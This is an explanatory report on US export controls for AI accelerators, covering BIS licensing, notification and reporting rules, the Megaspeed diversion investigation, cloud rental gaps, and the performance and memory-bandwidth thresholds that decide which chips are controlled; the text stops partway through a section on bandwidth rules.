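# Tracking AI chips abroad through export reporting and notification rules

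## How chip export controls work and what they record

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get permission, or at least meet set conditions, before sending a sensitive good to another country. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI325X. These chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses.

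The main aim of the export controls is to keep certain buyers, above all Chinese ones, from getting large amounts of computing power. The controls also produce records, because exporters tell BIS what they are shipping, how much and to whom. A government that wants to know how many advanced chips are running abroad, who controls them and who rents them can start from those filings. It has to use them carefully, because they mostly record transactions, which is what BIS designed them to police.

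### From chip designer to data center

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, the main work in a neural network. Companies that sell accelerators, such as Nvidia and AMD, usually don't make them. They send design files to a foundry, a contract factory such as TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate packaging company then cuts the wafers into dies. It joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the processor with data, and tests the result. Packaging can change a chip's legal status by changing its performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that a package of several dies has a higher performance score than any die inside it, while a single-die chip may lose some performance during packaging and testing.

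After that, the chip goes into a server and becomes harder to track. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build servers around its chips, including Dell, HPE, Gigabyte, Lenovo and Super Micro, or from resellers, who get their stock from distributors. There are only a few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are a great many resellers, most of them small and spread around the world. So the firm that delivers a rack of servers to a data center may never have dealt with the chip's designer. By then, the chip may also have crossed several borders without entering the United States.

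### Which chips and which shipments the rules reach

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and every entry on it has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. The two most relevant entries are 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of operations per second adjusted for how many bits each number uses.

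Counting chips by codes 3A090 and 4A090 alone would miss products that meet the performance thresholds but are classified under a different entry, for instance because they also have encryption functions. The codes for these products carry the suffix ".z", which BIS's *Part 758* requires exporters to put at the start of the item description on their export declarations.

BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. The EAR also apply to foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, or more than 10 percent for a few sanctioned destinations. A chip made in Taiwan could fall outside these criteria but still be covered by the foreign direct product rule. That rule covers a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if a major component of the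 plant that made it is itself such a product. For 3A090 and 4A090 items, the rule applies to every destination.

A chip also remains under American jurisdiction after delivery. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Both can require permission, just as an export from the United States can. A foreign reseller who breaks these rules is liable. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, meaning to move them to a person, place or use that BIS had not authorized.

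Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the parties. After the 2023 rules, CSET explained that an H100 bound for a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would need a license and probably get one. An H100 for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany would also need one, because Tencent's headquarters are in China. An H100 for a German company in Germany would not, and that is still broadly the case. Much of the world's legitimate trade in AI chips goes to places where exporters don't need a license from BIS, so license records alone would undercount the chips abroad.

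### The rules since 2022

BIS first imposed controls on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Those controls covered China and Macau. The October 2023 rule changed the performance tests, added 43 countries, according to CSET, and took the location of a buyer's headquarters into account for the first time. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Two rules followed a day apart in January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiered licensing worldwide, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), aimed at foundries and packagers. In May 2025, under the new Trump administration,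 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though the text remained in the regulations. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) followed on November 19, 2026. It restricts the supply of chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

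The rescission was nearly total, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

The November rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". According to a footnote, the reason is an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. "Advanced SI semiconductors" therefore means AI chips, not a new, more powerful class of hardware.

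### Six duties that are easy to confuse

News reports tend to conflate several obligations that differ a lot in what the government learns and whether it learns this in time to act.

A **license** is individual permission. Under BIS's *Part 748*, only someone in the United States, normally the exporter, can apply for a license to export, but a foreign party can also apply for a license to reexport. The applicant files before the shipment and names every party to the deal, and the chips may not be shipped if BIS refuses. BIS keeps applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official agrees to release them, so outsiders cannot simply add them up.

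A **license exception** is permission already written into the regulations. An exporter who decides that a shipment meets the conditions can send it without applying for a license, but must enter the exception's three-letter code on any export declaration. Under BIS's *Part 740*, the agency can suspend or revoke an exception without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, and order goods already on their way to be returned or unloaded at a port of call. However, BIS can only stop shipments it knows about, and an exception by itself gives it little warning.

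A **notification** tells BIS about a shipment before it happens. The main example for chips is License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which covers certain less powerful chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The exporter or reexporter must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024), BIS uses those days to review the chip's performance, the parties, and the volume and value of the order before it allows use of the exception. CSET calls this an "expedited license", which seems fair because the exporter still has to wait and BIS can still object.

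Exporters file a **report** after a shipment or at set intervals. BIS's Part 743, for example, requires exporters to report twice a year on certain goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on arms and dual-use exports. It does not require these reports for reexports. For certain high-performance computers, BIS requires a report after each shipment. The November 2026 rule also lets exporters send chips without a license to US-headquartered companies in the five newly listed countries, provided they report. By the time a report arrives, the goods have usually gone, so BIS can use it to investigate or to restrict later shipments, but not to stop the shipment it covers.

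A **certification** is a formal statement that something is true or will be done, usually made by the filer as part of one of the other filings. Anyone who uses a license exception certifies, by using it, that the shipment meets the conditions. Some of the January 2026 license terms in the Federal Register are similar assurances about the future, such as that the buyer will screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties do not get remote access. A certification does not give BIS a separate waiting period, but BIS can enforce it later, since a false statement can itself be a violation.

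**Recordkeeping** rules require no filing unless an official asks. Under BIS's Part 762, the parties to a transaction must keep contracts, correspondence, invoices and similar records for five years. That period starts at the export, any known reexport or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. BIS can demand the records and can subpoena people in the United States who refuse. The records can help reconstruct a chip's path after something has gone wrong, but they do not stop a shipment. The August 2026 text expressly requires exporters to keep serial numbers for exported firearms, but not for AI chips.

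### Shipments are not the same as chips in use

The filings mostly concern the *flow* of chips, which is the number that move into a country over some period. The *installed stock* is the number present and usable there at a given time. Today's stock is last year's stock plus the chips that have since arrived and gone into service, minus those that have left, broken down or been retired.

A license file records what BIS allowed, so it is a poor record even of the flow of chips. Suppose BIS licenses 20,000 accelerators for a data center in Malaysia, and the exporter ships 12,000 before the license expires. Of these, 2,000 sit in a warehouse waiting for a power connection, and the owner later sells another 1,000 to a company across town. The license file would still show 20,000 chips, although only 9,000 are running at the site.

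The export declaration, officially called Electronic Export Information (EEI), comes closer to a count of chips abroad. It is separate from the six duties above, and customs, census and export control officials all use it. Someone in the United States files it, generally before departure for controlled chips. It gives the names and addresses of the parties, the control list code, the quantity, the value and the legal basis for the shipment. In the invented case, if all the chips left from the United States, the declared quantities would add up to 12,000, or to 1,500 if the exporter shipped the chips in eight-chip servers and declared the servers. But a declaration records a particular transaction, and nobody amends it later when a chip fails, sits in a box or is taken elsewhere by a new owner.

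It also covers only exports from the United States. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to a French company's data center in France is subject to the EAR, but by default the shipment produces neither a US license application nor a US export declaration. The seller's invoice may be the only record.

BIS could ask operators how many chips they hold, and it does ask Data Center Validated End Users, which it has approved in advance to receive chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Outside this program, they write, the quantities in license applications and export filings "capture cumulative shipments rather than current on-site inventories", and the general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs.

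Even a complete inventory of chips and their owners would not show who rents them. A company in Shanghai can run its models on chips in Johor without owning or importing any. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position. A data center that starts renting more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China may now need a license for chips it already has.

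## Why governments want to count AI chips in other countries

When US officials explain the chip controls, they mostly talk about keeping China from using the chips, and say less about counting them. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that advanced AI could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. A BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping hardware.

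To enforce limits like these and tell whether they are working, BIS needs some idea of how many chips are where and who has them. Outside analysts have other uses for a count, such as estimating China's total computing power or preparing to verify a treaty. These purposes require different kinds of count.

### What to count, and how precisely

Catching diversion is the purpose closest to BIS's daily work. BIS added its five new countries in November because it saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. To detect diversion, investigators have to match particular chips to a particular place and holder, ideally by serial number. A national total doesn't help much, because Malaysia's total would stay the same if 1,000 chips left a data center there for Shenzhen in the same month that 1,000 new ones arrived. Diverted quantities can also be tiny. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyzes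 trade and corporate records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts.

An estimate of how much AI a rival can train and run can be a lot rougher. An error of 50,000 chips in a million probably wouldn't change anyone's view of China's overall position. The estimate should measure computing power rather than chips, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. It should also include the computing power that the rival's companies own at home, own abroad and rent. Analysts can make this kind of estimate without seeing export filings. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers from the company's reported revenue, and does not explicitly model smuggled chips.

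To see who rents computing power, a government needs each customer's name and ultimate parent company, how much computing power the customer rents, and for how long. It also has to add up each customer's rentals across data centers, because a customer could spread them among several. For enforcement, these totals must be most precise near the legal limit. The purpose of the computing also matters, because the November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what online shoppers and social media users see next, which BIS does not consider the same threat.

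To judge whether an export control works, a government needs chip counts made the same way before and after the control began. If smugglers responded to a new rule by switching to a route that nobody records, recorded shipments would fall and the rule would look like a success. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements, so it will need figures by country. Members of Congress also look at results. In a letter to the Commerce Department on November 12, 2026, senators cited estimates that China's most advanced AI is six to nine months behind America's, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That lag alone doesn't show what the controls contributed, so a good series of chip counts would help.

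The most demanding purpose, proposed by analysts, is preparing to verify an international agreement. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a possible agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. Governments would have to find nearly all the chips, possibly including those at military sites, and then convince their rivals that they had. The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. If inspectors found 95 percent of a million chips, 50,000 would still be missing, and Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000. Barnett also argues that tracking new chips as they are made is considerably easier than finding old ones after their sale, because a few factories make almost all new chips. If that is right, a government that might want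 such an agreement in ten years has a reason to start keeping records now.

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

For most of these purposes, it matters who controls a chip as well as where it is. In 2026, US officials disagreed about whether their rules still covered chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The license requirement at issue took effect in November 2023. It applies when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, so it would cover exports to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, BIS first put this requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering one group of chips and computers, the ".a" items, to section 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing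 the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters began to ask whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement for those items.

On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Its author alleged that nothing now kept Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips. Two days later, BIS issued guidance saying that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along and exporters still needed licenses. BIS added that bona fide data center operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

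The argument continued. Tech Times, citing a Bloomberg report, describes a week of internal dispute over whether the administration had accidentally left a loophole open, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times says the loophole was open for about 18 months, although only about 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

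License records could not have shown how many chips were in the disputed shipments, because a seller who believed no license was necessary would not have applied for one. If the chips left from the United States, the export declaration would give the subsidiary's name and its address in, say, Singapore, but an official would have to find out separately that its parent was in Shanghai. There might be no US filing for chips that left from Taiwan.

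### Why renters left no record

A Chinese company could also use the chips without owning them. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing made this lawful in most cases and kept it out of the records.

The reason is what BIS considers an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long counted physical shipments, transfers of code and offers of software for download abroad as exports. But BIS did not consider it an export when a company let foreigners use software on its US server without letting them download it or giving them any code, license key or controlled technology. It treated rented computing power similarly.

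If a data center in Johor, Malaysia buys 1,000 accelerators, any export filing lists the data center's owner as the recipient. A company in Beijing can then rent all 1,000 for a year, send its data over the internet and get back a trained model. Because no chip has moved, the rental is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and it requires no license or declaration. The data center presumably has contracts and bills that name the customer, but the EAR gave it no general duty to send them to BIS. If the Beijing company had instead set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy the chips, it would have needed a license.

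*Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025) reports that some security officials and politicians called renting AI chips to Chinese companies a loophole, while Nvidia saw it as part of keeping America ahead in AI. Even under the November 2026 rule, smaller rentals to Chinese companies can go unrecorded.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centers in Southeast Asia, involves questions of ownership, renting and possible diversion. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government. 7Road split off its overseas business as Megaspeed in 2023. On paper, Megaspeed now belongs to a shell company owned by a Singaporean director. Nvidia investigated and concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders,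 but C4ADS finds a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Ownership matters because a Chinese-owned Megaspeed would have needed licenses for its chips.

The import records are surprisingly good. The New York Times obtained Malaysian shipping data showing that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. One entry, dated June 27, 2024, is for $25.4 million of servers containing Nvidia H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The seller was Aivres, a California company. Its parent is Inspur, a Chinese firm on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties that exporters generally can't supply without a special license. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is a US company. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg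 later used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to count at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

It was much harder to find out what happened to the chips after they arrived. A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, three people familiar with the inspection told the Times. Boxed equipment is suspicious because a company can show it to inspectors and ship it elsewhere after they leave, but a data center may also keep equipment in boxes while it waits for power or cabling.

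The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes reports that the June check took place in Singapore. The customs data showed the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, so the check is unlikely to have produced a count of them.

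Nvidia's teams also visited the data centers and saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, while the customs data implied more than 68,000, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia replied that it had also inspected warehouses and that none of the hardware had gone to China, but it would not say whether the chips in the warehouses made up the difference.

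Even a full count of the chips would not have shown who was using them. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed rented chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, which US rules allowed at the time. About two years after the investigation began, there was apparently still no count that everyone accepted. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

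Later that month, some Blackwell hardware did turn up in China. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a company had pledged a Blackwell server rack as collateral for a bank loan and included the serial number in its paperwork. The rack was at a site linked to Alice Huang. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Gigabyte, the Taiwanese firm that built the rack, matched the number to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. This is strong evidence about one rack of 72 chips, but it reveals little about the rest of Megaspeed's imports, and there is no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site. The serial number came to light through a Chinese loan filing, not an export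 record.

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List from November 23, but as of December 1 the authorities had not established a violation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Malaysia is still checking whether the company reexported chips. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips and has required one to export them only since July 2025, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Singapore says it asked for US help in September 2025 and got "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

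Senator Cotton (2025) asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to US chip companies. House Democrats now want to know whether Nvidia interfered with the investigation, after a Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had contacted investigators directly in August 2025. BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and get guidance, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

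### Whether the number of chips matters so much

It is reasonable to doubt that counting chips is worth the effort. The same chips can recommend videos or help design a weapon, and a count does not distinguish between these uses. Developers also keep finding ways to use less computing, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Two years from now, matching a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 chips at the low estimate and three at the high one. A trained model can also run on a handful of chips, too few for any plausible export record to pick out.

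China also makes its own AI chips, notably Huawei's Ascend line, and the ones it installs in its own data centers do not appear in US export filings. US controls encourage this production, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out. As China makes more of its own chips, US records can cover a smaller share of its computing power.

A government has to know where chips are before it can check how they are used. Finding them is still feasible because, by Barnett's account, relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Better algorithms don't make large stocks of chips worthless, because a company with 100,000 chips can use the same improvements as a company with 1,000. But as algorithms improve, a count designed to catch forbidden training runs has to get more precise every year, and if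 they improve at the fast end of Barnett's range, it would soon be hopeless.

One objection to counting exported chips is that China also makes its own. Tom's Hardware replies that Huawei's chips had improved by late 2025 but still lagged behind Nvidia's in software, and that even Chinese firms that publicly promoted local chips often trained their large models on Nvidia hardware. Smuggled chips were only a small part of China's total, but could still help a leading developer. This reply will weaken as Chinese chips improve. Anyone estimating China's total capacity already has to add domestic production from other sources. The objection matters much less for tracking diversion and renting, because Huawei's output doesn't affect whether a rack in Shanghai was supposed to be in Malaysia.

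## Performance thresholds: processing power and memory bandwidth

Whether exporters must file paperwork on a chip depends first on the chip's performance. BIS measures this mainly by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Since late 2024 it has also used memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The limits are public, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that score just below them. Companies can export such chips in bulk without applying for a license, so the limits BIS chooses affect how much the US government can learn about foreign computing power.

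### How to score a chip

A neural network does one small calculation over and over: it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. BIS's February 2025 text of entry 3A090 turns the speed of that calculation into a score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest result counts.

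Nvidia lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the large-server version of its H100. Multiplying by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the peak is 989 trillion, which gives 15,824. The two scores nearly match because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. Without the bit length in the formula, a chip would seem twice as powerful whenever its maker quoted the shorter format.

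Nvidia also advertises a figure of 3,958 trillion for the H100. This figure applies only when software has set half the numbers in the model to zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. BIS disregards this "sparse" figure and uses the ordinary "dense" one.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimeters. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

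Anyone can calculate these figures from a datasheet, which is convenient for exporters and BIS, but the figures measure theoretical peak performance. Meta reported that its H100s reached only 38 to 43 percent of that peak while training Llama 3, its large language model. Adding up the TPP of a country's chips therefore gives an upper limit on their performance and will probably overstate how much computing they actually do.

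### The limits in 3A090

BIS sorts chips into two paragraphs, 3A090.a for the more powerful ones and 3A090.b for a band below them. Each paragraph has two tests, and a chip is covered if it meets either one. The table applies BIS's thresholds to the H100 and to the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368 and its performance density is about 2.9.

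| Test | TPP | Performance density | H100 (15,832; 19.4) | H20 (2,368; 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | meets it | TPP too low |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | meets it | density too low |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | above the band | TPP too low by 32 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | above the band | density too low by about 0.3 |

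The H20 falls short of the b.1 threshold by little more than 1 percent. If Nvidia had made it slightly faster, exporters would have had to get a license or give BIS advance notice before sending it to China, but they didn't have to do either until April 2025.

These performance limits still appear to be in force. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule doesn't mention any changes to them. The rule did change the list of destinations where the limits matter.

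### Why density replaced interconnect speed

The original limits, from October 2022, used a different second measure: "interconnect" speed, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips. A chip needed a license only if it reached about 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and also had an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Interconnect speed was included because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly have to swap partial results, and those with slow links spend more of their time waiting.

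The A100, Nvidia's leading chip when BIS was drafting the rule, had a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed to 400, left the processing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made a similar change to the H100 and called it the H800, the chip in the servers that Aivres flew from Los Angeles to Megaspeed's subsidiary in 2024. Skilled engineers could work around the slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, partly by writing software that overlapped communication with computation so that the chips spent less time idle.

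In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license however slow its links were. That change alone would have let a designer avoid the license requirement by cutting a powerful chip into smaller ones and selling more of them. Four quarters of an H100 would each have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and a.2 would cover it. A designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP of 1,583, to get below a.2's floor of 1,600.

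A designer can also lower the density by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon, as Nvidia did with the H20. This is legal but expensive, since the buyer pays for a large die that does little computing for its size. The density limit therefore works somewhat like a tax on computing power for buyers in restricted countries. BIS seems to have based this limit on the A100 too. That chip's 826-square-millimeter die gives it a density of 6.04, just above the limit of 5.92.

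BIS also wanted to simplify the calculations. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it worked on the parameters with its industry advisory committees and then replaced the four-part test with the current paragraphs.

### Packages, servers and gaming cards

Many recent accelerators consist of several dies, or "chiplets", in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, have two large ones. BIS adds up TPP over all the processing units on an "integrated circuit", a term that includes multichip packages, so the two dies count as one chip. The density calculation counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar (raised) transistors, which foundries use in their more advanced processes. It excludes memory and older, cheaper logic. Otherwise, a designer could lower the density by adding cheap silicon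 to the package.

BIS does not add up the TPP of separate chips on a circuit board or in a server. A server is controlled if it contains a chip that reaches the limits. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100, but a server containing them stays below the 3A090 limits, just as a single H20 does.

The limits also depend on what the chip is for. A note in 3A090 excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more remain in 3A090.a even if they are for gaming, although exporters may be able to send gaming chips under a license exception. BIS presumably wanted to avoid licensing ordinary graphics cards, but the note can, oddly, leave a chip uncontrolled when one with less processing power is controlled. Nvidia's L4, a small data center card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6,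 so it falls in 3A090.a. The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia made for China, has a TPP of about 4,750 and falls outside 3A090.

Under the note, a chip's classification depends on how the seller designed and marketed it, so a buyer can put gaming cards in a data center without changing their classification. The exemption carries over to computers, so exempt gaming cards do not make a server a controlled computer. A count based on filings for 3A090 and 4A090 would miss all of this hardware. The omission probably matters little for estimates of frontier training, since gaming cards lack the fast links that large training runs need, but a university laboratory or a small company can do a lot of useful AI work on them.

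These tests are harder for a foundry to apply than for a designer, because the foundry may have to rely on what the designer says about the chip's capabilities and who will use it. BIS therefore has foundries and packagers presume that an advanced logic chip is a data center chip in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. One way is to attest, under certain conditions, that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the February 2025 text raises this limit to 35 billion for 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but gives no figure for 2028.

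The foundry may estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors per square millimeter that its process can make. If that maximum is 140 million, the H100's 814-square-millimeter die would come out at 114 billion transistors, although Nvidia puts the real total at 80 billion. BIS accepts this overestimate because a chip that comes in under the limit this way is certainly under it in fact. At the same density, any die larger than about 214 square millimeters would exceed the limit of 30 billion, so the foundry would need a more careful estimate or another way to rebut the presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule narrowed the options for some chips, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

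### What memory bandwidth does

A processor holds only a small amount of data on its own die. The rest, including the billions of numbers that make up a language model, is stored in separate memory chips called DRAM, and the processor has to fetch it before calculating with it. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can fetch this data.

Memory bandwidth depends mainly on how many wires connect the processor to the memory and how fast each wire carries data. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack DRAM dies, run vertical connections through them and place the stack right beside the processor, where there is room for 1,024 data wires per stack. In the HBM3 generation, each wire carries up to 6.4 billion bits per second, so one stack carries up to 819 gigabytes per second. An H100 has five stacks running at a somewhat lower speed, for a total of 3,350 gigabytes per second.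 The H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, has faster memory than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second.

Whether processing power or memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed depends on the job. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at 8 bits each, occupies 30 gigabytes. To produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word, the chip has to read every parameter once and do about two operations with each. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the reading takes about 9 milliseconds. The 60 billion operations take only 0.03 milliseconds, so the chip spends almost all its time reading from memory. An H20 needs 7.5 milliseconds for the reading and 0.2 for the arithmetic, so it generates text for a single user about a fifth faster than an H100.

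When a busy service generates text for many users at once, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every user. Adding users therefore increases the arithmetic but not the number of parameter reads. The H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at about 295.

In training, a chip uses each parameter on thousands of tokens at a time and does about six operations per parameter for each token. A batch of 16,000 tokens takes 2.88 quadrillion operations. At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, the H100 does these in 2.9 seconds and the H20 in 19.5. Even reading all the parameters three times takes only about 0.05 seconds on either chip.

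| Job, for a 30-billion-parameter model | H100 | H20 | What limits the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for 1 user | 112 tokens/s | 133 tokens/s | memory |
| Text for 200 users | 22,300 tokens/s | 4,900 tokens/s | arithmetic |
| Training on 16,000 tokens | 2.9 s | 19.5 s | arithmetic |

These are best cases. In a long conversation, the chip must also read stored data about everything so far, and users can't share that data, so memory can remain the bottleneck even with many users. The training example would not fit on a single chip, so a developer would spread it over several and lose some time to communication. Some training work now also depends on memory, because developers train models to reason by having them generate many long attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, and generating those attempts relies on memory.

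### Bandwidth in the rules

BIS first limited memory bandwidth in December 2024, starting with the memory itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) explains that advanced AI models and supercomputers need the capacity and bandwidth that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. China was trying to make its own accelerators, and a designer who could get a processor from a Chinese foundry would still have needed fast memory. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of package area.

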